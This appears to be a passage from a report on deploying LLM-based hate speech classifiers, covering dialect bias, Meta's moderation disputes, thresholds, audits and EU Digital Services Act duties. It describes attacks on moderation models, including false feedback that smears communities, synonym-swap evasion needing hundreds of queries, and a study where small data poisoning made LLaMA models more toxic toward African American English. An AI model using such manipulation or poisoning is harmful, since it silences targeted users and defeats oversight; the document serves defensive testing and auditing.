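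Telling the classifier who wrote the post might help, since the same words can be friendly from one author and hostile from another. But attackers can fake this information. If the prompt includes the account's biography, they can use it to claim that they belong to the group they are attacking.

The problem extends to ordinary slang. *SLAyiNG* (2025) tested two older toxicity classifiers on a collection of queer slang. Examples with reclaimed slurs scored highest overall, but some other terms scored just as high. One classifier gave its highest scores to gay men's slang and the other to bisexual women's, so changing the classifier may only change who gets flagged.

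Counter-speech, which answers or condemns hate, often has to quote it. The small models in Bateni's tests misjudged most posts denouncing hate, even without an attacker. A smear campaign against people who document abuse could therefore exploit an error that these models already make.

For languages with little training text, there are more warnings about moderation errors than measurements of them. APC's *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia* argues that Meta's staff cuts in 2026 will hurt users in regions where its moderation had already failed, but it doesn't measure error rates. Research has a similar gap. Vergani (2026), in *Can AI reliably detect online hate?*, summarises a review by Iftikhar and Ayyasamy in which only 20 of 56 studies of hate speech detection fully reported an analysis of fairness or bias. Meta's new systems cover far more languages than its old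 ones, but they may still often misjudge posts in those languages.

### How a small push becomes an unequal one

When a classifier gives some users' harmless posts higher hate scores than others', attackers can more easily make those users look hateful. Suppose a platform sends posts scoring above 0.6 to a reviewer and removes those above 0.9. A harmless post in standard English scores 0.30 and one in a dialect scores 0.50, so both stay up. False feedback then multiplies the odds of "hateful" by ten for each post. The standard English post rises to 0.81 and goes to a reviewer, who can clear it. The dialect post rises to 0.91, and the platform removes it without review.

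These scores are invented, and real feedback wouldn't move every post by the same factor. The nearest experiment used models that write text. In *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025) trained LLaMA models on data containing a small amount of poisoned text. The models' responses to African American English became significantly more toxic, while responses to standard English hardly changed. The effect was stronger in the larger models. Whether poisoning a moderation classifier would have the same uneven effect is untested, but the possibility is a good reason to break down the results of every attack test by dialect.

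### Complaints about Meta, and its reply

The largest current deployment, at Meta, has drawn many complaints. In July 2026 the New York Times reported on wrongful account bans there. According to Constantin's summary of the story, Meta accused Camille Hanson, who taught English through accounts with nearly a million followers, of fraud and deception. It rejected her appeal a week later and told her she could not ask for another review. Athenia Rodney, who runs the group JuneteenthNY, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers seized them. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a person review appeals.

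In November, Meta employees raised related concerns with the Guardian. According to Harrison Dupré, they said the AI systems struggle with nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and often remove posts that should stay up. Some teams had shrunk to two-thirds or half of their former size, and users found it harder to get mistakes corrected.

Meta disputes this description, citing the tests in which its newer systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans and found 10% more violations. It also says users can appeal and it applies the same rules to everyone. In response to the July story, its spokesman added that older tools had banned all five accounts the Times had asked about. If so, those cases are evidence about Meta's appeals process but not about its new models.

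Neither side has published enough to settle the matter. Petitions and interviews can't show how common an error is, because the people who come forward are those with a grievance. The employees know the systems from inside but offered no error rates. Meta has error rates, but an average improvement of 13% doesn't show how many mistakes remain or in which languages.

Both accounts could be true at once. Suppose the platform in the invented example adopts a new classifier that wrongly flags 13% fewer harmless posts. In an ordinary week, wrongful flags fall from 9,900 to about 8,610. If the same smear campaign succeeds against the new classifier, the total rises to about 9,570, which is still 3% lower than in an ordinary week with the old classifier. The platform could truthfully announce an improvement while one community was losing a fifth of its posts.

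The choice of denominator matters just as much. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put the same mistakes at about one in ten removals and less than one in a thousand posts overall. A rate just under one in a thousand would mean nearly 100 million wrongful removals for every 100 billion posts. By mid-2026, about 91% of removals on Facebook and 92% on Instagram were correct, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). These figures are global averages across all of Meta's rules, so they don't measure the precision of its hate speech classifier, and they exclude missed abuse.

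### Telling an attack from an ordinary mistake

The July and November reports concern errors in general and do not show that anyone deliberately manipulated a classifier. In Rodney's case, attackers did take over the accounts, but nothing in the story indicates that they meant to trigger a ban. A sudden burst of errors isn't proof of an attack either. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) describes a very brief period in late 2025 when false positives more than doubled, and attributes the increase to a bug.

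A platform could tell the two apart using records it mostly already has. For each disputed decision, it needs the exact text, the classifier version, the score at every step, and the times and contents of any reports or feedback. Staff can then repeat the decision under controlled conditions and compare the affected posts with similar ones.

| Check | Ordinary error more likely | Manipulation more likely |
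|---|---|---|
| Judge a wrongly removed post again without the reports or feedback | The classifier still flags it | The classifier now passes it |
| Judge a missed hateful post again with its wording made plain | The classifier still misses it | The classifier now catches it |
| Compare with similar posts that nobody reported | They have the same error rate | Their error rate is much lower |
| Look at when the errors began | After a change to the model, prompt or threshold | After a public call to report or post |

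No single row is conclusive evidence of deliberate manipulation, since many sincere users may misread the same joke, and people adopt new slang without meaning to evade anything. To establish intent, investigators need evidence about the accounts, such as one person trying a dozen spellings of the same threat, or a forum thread that names the target.

The audit also has to sample posts from the community under attack. In the invented example, 1,000 random harmless posts would include about five from the smeared community, with one wrongly flagged, which is too few to support a conclusion. A sample of 200 random posts from that community would include about 40 wrongful flags instead of the usual two. The team must therefore decide which groups to sample before it knows which one is under attack, and it should add a sample whenever a community complains of sudden removals.

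Users and outside researchers can't run these checks because they don't have the records. McConnell lists information that platforms should give a penalized user, including the rule they broke, whether and how AI judged their content, and whether a government asked for the action. That would show a smeared user where to direct an appeal. To show that false reports caused the removal, the platform would also have to disclose whether reports preceded the decision and whether the classifier received them as input. It can do this without naming the people who filed them.

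## Deciding whether to deploy, and with what limits

Nookala and colleagues advise practitioners to "exercise caution" when they apply prompt-based few-shot learning to tasks like hate speech detection, but they don't say what a cautious platform would do. A platform must first decide how much the classifier may do without a person, because the same wrong flag can either waste thirty seconds of a reviewer's time or cause a user to lose an account.

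### What the classifier may do alone

The percentages in this table are judgements rather than research findings. Each platform should set its own before it sees any test results.

| Action | Cost of a mistake | Condition | May a few-shot classifier do it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank posts for review | A reviewer's time | Reviewers find more violating posts per hour than in the current queue | Yes |
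| Reduce a post's reach | The author loses readers, often without knowing | At least 90% of affected posts break the rules, and the limit lapses after 24 hours unless a reviewer confirms it | Briefly |
| Remove a post | The author loses the post and may get a strike | At least 95% of removed posts break the rules, overall and in every group and language tested | Only after a live trial, and without a strike |
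| Suspend an account | The user loses contacts, an archive and perhaps an income | A person has read the posts concerned | No |

An ordinary test set is usually too small to show that a classifier meets the condition for removal. Precision depends on the share of all posts that are hateful (*π*), the share of those that the classifier catches (*r*) and the share of harmless posts that it wrongly flags (*f*):

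$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi r}{\pi r+(1-\pi)f}$$

If 1% of posts are hateful and the classifier catches half of them, 95% precision requires *f* to be no higher than about 0.027%, or one wrong flag per 3,800 harmless posts. To show that with 95% confidence, the team would have to run about 11,300 harmless posts through the classifier without a single wrong flag. A perfect result on the 200 harmless posts in the test protocol shows only that *f* is probably below 1.5%. If *f* were 1.5%, precision would be 25%.

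A shadow test takes much less work. The classifier scores live posts without acting on them, and people label a random 300 of the posts it would have removed. If at most 8 are harmless, the team can be 95% confident that precision is above 95%. Repeating this for ten groups takes 3,000 labels, or 25 hours at 30 seconds a post. The result applies only to the weeks sampled. Planted examples or false feedback can lower precision later, so staff need to keep sampling after launch.

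### Starting now or waiting for labels

A platform facing a new kind of hateful post has three main options.

| Option | Earliest start | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human review only | At once, if trained reviewers are available | People can weigh context and ask others about unfamiliar slang | Limited volume, and the work can harm reviewers |
| Fully trained classifier | Usually several months | Highest accuracy under attack in the five-way comparison | Too late for a short campaign, and synonym swaps can still fool it |
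| Few-shot classifier as a stopgap | Within days | Can respond while a campaign is under way | Less tested, and its examples may come from the attackers |

There is a strong case for deploying a new classifier quickly if it only ranks posts for review. Suppose a new code word appears in 500 hateful posts a week and the existing classifier misses them all. HateGuard's developers estimated that collecting data, labelling it and training a model takes about six months. In that time, 13,000 of these posts would stay up unless users reported them. A few-shot classifier that found only 40% of them would send 5,200 to reviewers. Its wrong flags would take up reviewers' time but would not remove any posts.

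Waiting to deploy makes more sense when the classifier would remove posts by itself. A thorough adaptive test takes weeks, and the first examples of a new code word rarely include enough harmless uses. A classifier deployed too early would therefore remove some posts that use the word innocently.

Temporary systems also tend to become permanent. In April 2020, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, argued that the automated moderation that platforms were adopting during the pandemic should be temporary. It warned that emergency measures tend to outlast the emergency. In *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (York and McSherry, 2026), the EFF revisits that warning and concludes that automation has become a permanent feature of moderation.

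A stopgap therefore needs an end date before it goes live. For example, it could lose its permissions after 90 days unless a named manager renews them based on a new test. Review produces labels that help the team meet that date. At 200 confirmed posts a week, the team in the example would have 2,000 hateful posts after ten weeks, perhaps enough to train a conventional classifier. But the few-shot classifier would have found all of these posts, so a successor trained only on them could miss the same kinds of posts it missed. The team should add to the training data posts that users reported and a random sample of posts that the classifier passed.

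A platform can also use an LLM to write training data instead of using it to classify live posts. Tech Policy Press' *Researchers Explore the Use of LLMs for Content Moderation* describes classifiers that rated positive mentions of protected groups as likely discrimination, because the training data mentioned those groups mostly in hateful posts. Adding LLM-written texts that balanced toxic and harmless mentions of each group reduced the false positives. People checked every stage, and the team measured each group separately. This takes longer than writing a prompt, but the LLM never processes an attacker's post.

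### Conditions for release

A team should write down what counts as passing before it starts testing, because almost any result can look acceptable to people who want to launch. A sensible minimum is that the new classifier does at least as well as the system it replaces on the same held-out posts and under the same adaptive attack, and that it does not easily change its answers in response to false objections.

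The pass mark should apply to the worst-protected group as well as the average. In the invented test report in the section on rewritten posts, attackers succeeded on 42% of all the posts that the classifier had caught, but on 58% of the caught posts aimed at the worst-protected group. With a limit of 50%, the classifier passes on average but fails for that group. The team could still release it for ranking while people review every report from members of the group. A rate measured on 40 posts is uncertain by about 15 percentage points either way, and reducing that to 10 points takes around 100 posts per group.

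The classifier shouldn't act alone in a language the team hasn't tested it in. According to leaked internal documents described by EFF, Meta's algorithms for detecting terrorist content had wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic content 77% of the time. Test labels can also be wrong. EFF cites a 2025 Center for Democracy and Technology report that found inconsistent and inaccurate labels in datasets for Maghrebi Arabic and Kiswahili, partly because companies had hired few annotators who speak them. The people who label a test set therefore need to speak the language as its users do.

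Overall accuracy should not be a criterion for deployment. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collected the figures that eight large platforms published for the second half of 2025. Facebook reported an accuracy of 1.00, a precision of 0.96 and a recall of 0.52 for its automated moderation. Accuracy can be that high with a recall of 0.52 because most posts are harmless. If one post in 1,000 breaks the rules, a system with that precision and recall misses nearly half the violations but still classifies about 99.95% of posts correctly.

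### Choosing the threshold

The table shows results for three thresholds on the invented platform from the previous section, which has a million posts a week, 10,000 of them hateful. Each total adds missed hateful posts and wrongful removals, and in the last two columns one kind of error counts three times as much as the other.

| Remove posts scoring above | Hateful posts missed | Harmless posts removed | Total, equal weight | Total, wrongful removals count triple | Total, misses count triple |
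|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1,000 | 9,900 | 10,900 | 30,700 | 12,900 |
| 0.70 | 2,500 | 2,970 | 5,470 | 11,410 | 10,470 |
| 0.90 | 5,000 | 495 | 5,495 | 6,485 | 15,495 |

With equal weights, 0.70 and 0.90 are practically tied. 0.90 is clearly better if a wrongful removal counts as three misses, and 0.70 is clearly better if a miss counts as three wrongful removals. Only much heavier weights on misses favour 0.50. If a miss counts as ten wrongful removals, the total is 19,900 at 0.50, compared with 27,970 at 0.70. The weights express how bad the platform thinks each error is, which no experiment can determine, so policy staff should choose them, with advice from people who suffer each kind of error.

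A single threshold is rarely the best design. Suppose the platform removes posts scoring above 0.90 and sends those between 0.50 and 0.90 to reviewers, who get 13,405 posts a week, 4,000 of them hateful. If the reviewers judge 95% of the hateful posts and 95% of the harmless ones correctly, the platform misses 1,200 hateful posts and removes 965 harmless ones. Its weighted error total is then lower than that of every row in the table at all the weights considered, including ten to one (12,965 against 19,900). At 30 seconds a post, the review takes about 112 hours a week, or three full-time reviewers.

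Human review doesn't help with posts that score below 0.50, because reviewers never see them. In the earlier evasion campaign, 1,200 of the group's 2,000 posts (60%) scored below that threshold. They stay up unless the platform finds them another way.

### Watching the live system

To slow repeated probing, the platform should limit how many versions of a post a user can try, counting similar attempts across accounts. The synonym attack by Shen and colleagues needed 207 to 329 queries per text. With a limit of only 20 versions a day per account, an attacker with one account would need more than ten days, but a group with 17 accounts could finish in one. Delaying removal notices by a random interval also slows attackers, though the platform should still hide abusive posts immediately. Neither measure stops an attacker who works on a copy of the classifier.

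Software can group related attempts by looking for near-duplicate posts. It breaks each post into short overlapping pieces, then divides the number of pieces two posts share by the number of distinct pieces across the two. If the pieces are pairs of neighbouring words, "Away fans should stay home tonight" and "Away fans should stay home today" share four of six distinct pairs, so their similarity is 0.67. The software should first convert unusual characters to ordinary ones, or small changes in spelling will hide the match. It still misses complete paraphrases, and it also picks up football chants, petitions and jokes that thousands of people repeat, so a match should lead to a review rather than removal.

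Accounts that were created together, use the same device or repeatedly report the same people may belong to one campaign. A study of raids by /pol/ found that the targeted YouTube videos tended to share commenters, so such links can be visible. But relatives share devices and friends report the same abuse, so a link is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove a campaign by itself.

**Random audits.** People should regularly check a random sample of flagged posts and another of passed posts. The sample of passed posts is harder to get right. On the invented platform, the classifier passes about 981,000 posts in an ordinary week, and about 1,000 of them are hateful. The evasion campaign doubles that number, but an audit of 1,000 passed posts would still find only about two hateful ones instead of one. Auditors learn much more by sampling replies to people who are often attacked. Suppose that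 each of the group's 100 targets has 100 replies that stay up in a week, and that 2 of each target's 100 are normally abusive. A sample of 200 of these replies would contain about 4 abusive ones in an ordinary week and 24 during the campaign.

**Alarms on sudden shifts.** An alarm on the total number of flagged posts could miss both campaigns. In the ordinary week, the classifier flags 9,000 hateful and 9,900 harmless posts, for a total of 18,900. In the week with both campaigns, it flags 8,000 hateful and 10,850 harmless posts, for a total of 18,850. But flags for the smeared community rise from about 50 to 1,000. Chance alone would rarely move the 50 by more than about 20, so an alarm set at 75 would go off early in the week. Platforms need to count both flags and successful appeals by group, language and topic.

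**Rollback.** When an alarm is justified, staff should be able to restore the previous version within minutes, without waiting for a meeting. They also have to review the posts removed since the problem began, restore the harmless ones and cancel any resulting strikes. The previous version may have the same weakness, so staff should also be able to switch to a mode in which the classifier only ranks posts for reviewers. A rehearsal before launch will show whether there are enough reviewers for that.

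The evidence for these precautions is much thinner than the evidence that attacks work.

| Measure | Basis |
|---|---|
| Several prompts; attacked examples in the prompt; retraining against false objections | Laboratory experiments, mostly on small or older models |
| Limits on probing | Security practice; experiments show how many queries an attack needs, but did not test a limit |
| Near-duplicate and linked-account detection | Security practice; one measured campaign left such links |
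| Random audits | Sampling theory, which also gives the sample size |
| Alarms, rollback and an end date | Engineering practice |

### What EU law requires

The Digital Services Act requires platforms that serve users in the EU to take some of these precautions. EUR-Lex (2026), the EU's legal database, lists the act as in force.

Article 15, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires providers to report on their moderation, including any safeguards and "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of automated tools. It exempts micro and small enterprises unless they run a very large platform, meaning one with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Very large platforms must also break accuracy down by official language.

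Compliance with that last duty is poor. Trujillo and colleagues found that only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 official languages. X covered seven, Pinterest gave no breakdown, and Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country instead. YouTube reported a recall of 0.0015 for users' content, which would mean it caught 3 of every 2,000 violations. It probably calculated recall differently from the other platforms, so comparisons between platforms are unreliable.

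Article 17 requires every hosting service, whatever its size, to give users reasons when it restricts their content or accounts. Restrictions include demotion, or reduced reach. According to *Article 17*, an online guide to the law, the explanation must include the facts behind the decision, any use of automated decision-making, and whether the decision followed a formal notice from someone else. A user who suspects smearing needs this information. But a formal notice alleges illegal content, so a report that a post breaks the platform's own rules may not count as one.

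The records that platforms file under Article 17 also do not reliably show which decisions were automated. Trujillo and colleagues examined 630 million of these records. Facebook and Instagram labelled none of their decisions as fully automated, although their own reports describe extensive automated moderation. X labelled nearly all of its decisions as manual, even though it often acted almost immediately.

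Under Article 20, platforms other than micro and small ones must give users at least six months to complain about a decision, free of charge. Qualified staff must supervise the outcome, and the platform may not decide a complaint solely by automated means. A second LLM can therefore prepare an appeal decision, but it can't decide appeals without staff supervision. Users can also take a dispute to an independent certified body under Article 21.

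Article 23 requires platforms, after a warning, to temporarily suspend users who frequently post manifestly illegal content and to stop processing notices and complaints from people who frequently submit manifestly unfounded ones, as Prighter sets out. Platforms must assess each case individually, according to the text in legalblog.ie's *Online Platforms*. The article offers limited protection against a coordinated group, because if 200 people each file one false notice, none of them files frequently. Formal notices are also a small part of moderation. Facebook reported about 155,000 actions after such notices in the second half of 2025, compared with 172 million that it took on its own initiative under its own terms.

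Articles 34 and 35 of the Digital Services Act (Council of the EU, 2022) apply only to very large platforms and search engines. These services must assess systemic risks every year, and before they deploy any function likely to have a critical impact on those risks. Replacing the main hate speech classifier with an LLM would plausibly qualify, though the act doesn't mention classifiers. The assessment must cover both the spread of illegal content and harm to free expression and non-discrimination, so a platform has to examine wrongful removals as well as missed hate speech. It must also consider regional and linguistic differences and "intentional manipulation" of the service, including fake accounts and automated exploitation, which covers much of what an adaptive test measures.

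Article 35 then requires reasonable and effective countermeasures. Its examples include testing and adapting algorithms, improving how quickly and how well staff handle notices about illegal hate speech, and strengthening internal testing and documentation. Platforms must keep the documents supporting a risk assessment for at least three years, so a dated attack report with version numbers is also legally useful.

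These rules may change. On 4 December 2026 the European Commission asked for evidence on how well the Digital Services Act works, including its provisions on notices, complaints and dispute settlement. The call is open until 22 January 2027, and the evaluation of the act should be complete by November 2027, according to *Commission seeks feedback on Digital Services Act*.

### What the Oversight Board, EFF and CyberWell want

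In its October 2026 call for comments, the Oversight Board says LLM moderation could reduce wrongful removals, explain decisions better, find violations on a scale that older classifiers and people can't reach, spare reviewers some disturbing material and improve moderation in languages with little training text. The risks it lists are bias, invented facts, trouble with sarcasm, humour and coded language, and unreliable protection of human rights in a crisis.

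The Board asked the public six questions: how LLMs compare with existing systems, when a case should go to a person, how to use context without introducing bias, how well LLMs handle images, audio and less common languages, what to tell users about decisions and appeals, and how to test and audit the systems. None is directly about people who set out to manipulate a moderator, though an answer on testing could cover this. The Board has had confidential early access to Meta's system, so its eventual report may rest on evidence that outsiders can't check.

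The Board's co-chairs had already asked for more openness. In March, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, in *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, urged Meta to audit its models regularly, accept independent oversight and publish the results of its red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers. A detailed list of successful attacks would help real attackers, so Meta could publish success rates by language and type of attack and keep the rewritten posts private.

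EFF makes eight recommendations in the second of its two posts. Automation should help human moderators instead of replacing them. Companies should disclose when they use it, audit it for bias, especially in less common languages and conflict zones, and hold outside vendors to the same standards. They should also regularly publish assessments of how moderation affects human rights. Users should be able to add context to an appeal, and a person should decide it promptly, which goes further than Article 20. Lawmakers should not mandate automated moderation or dictate platforms' technical choices. EFF also endorses the Santa Clara Principles, under which companies should automate removals and suspensions only when they have "sufficiently high confidence" in the quality and accuracy of the process.

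CyberWell (2026) starts from abuse that platforms miss. It recommends working with subject experts; covering usernames, comments, images and audio as well as posts; testing accuracy across dialects, slang and irony; sending difficult cases to people; and publishing error rates and appeal results. CyberWell has an interest in the first recommendation because it is a partner of Meta, TikTok and YouTube and develops datasets and tools for moderation. Covering usernames has practical value, however. In a case the Oversight Board took up on 2 December (*Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case*, 2026), an Instagram account had a racial slur in its name and Romanian fascist leaders in its profile picture, and a classifier that reads only the text of posts would miss both.

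In its full submission, CyberWell also criticises inconsistent enforcement against accounts with large followings that repeatedly spread hate. Stricter enforcement would protect the people those accounts attack. It would also make smearing more rewarding, because false reports could cut a prominent critic off from a larger audience. Meta's ban procedures are already in dispute. In *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling*, Bell (2026) reported in June that the Board had "due process concerns" about them.

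EFF and CyberWell both acknowledge the two kinds of error and want people to handle difficult cases, so a platform can adopt human review and publish error rates without siding with either group. They differ over what to do when the evidence about a post is uncertain. EFF's demand for high confidence before an automated removal suggests a threshold like the invented platform's 0.90, which leaves 5,000 hateful posts up if nobody reviews the rest. CyberWell's emphasis on detecting coded hate suggests a lower threshold, which requires either removing more harmless posts or hiring many more reviewers. If the platform publishes how it weighs the errors, for example by counting one wrongful removal as much as three misses, both groups can at least argue about that weighting.
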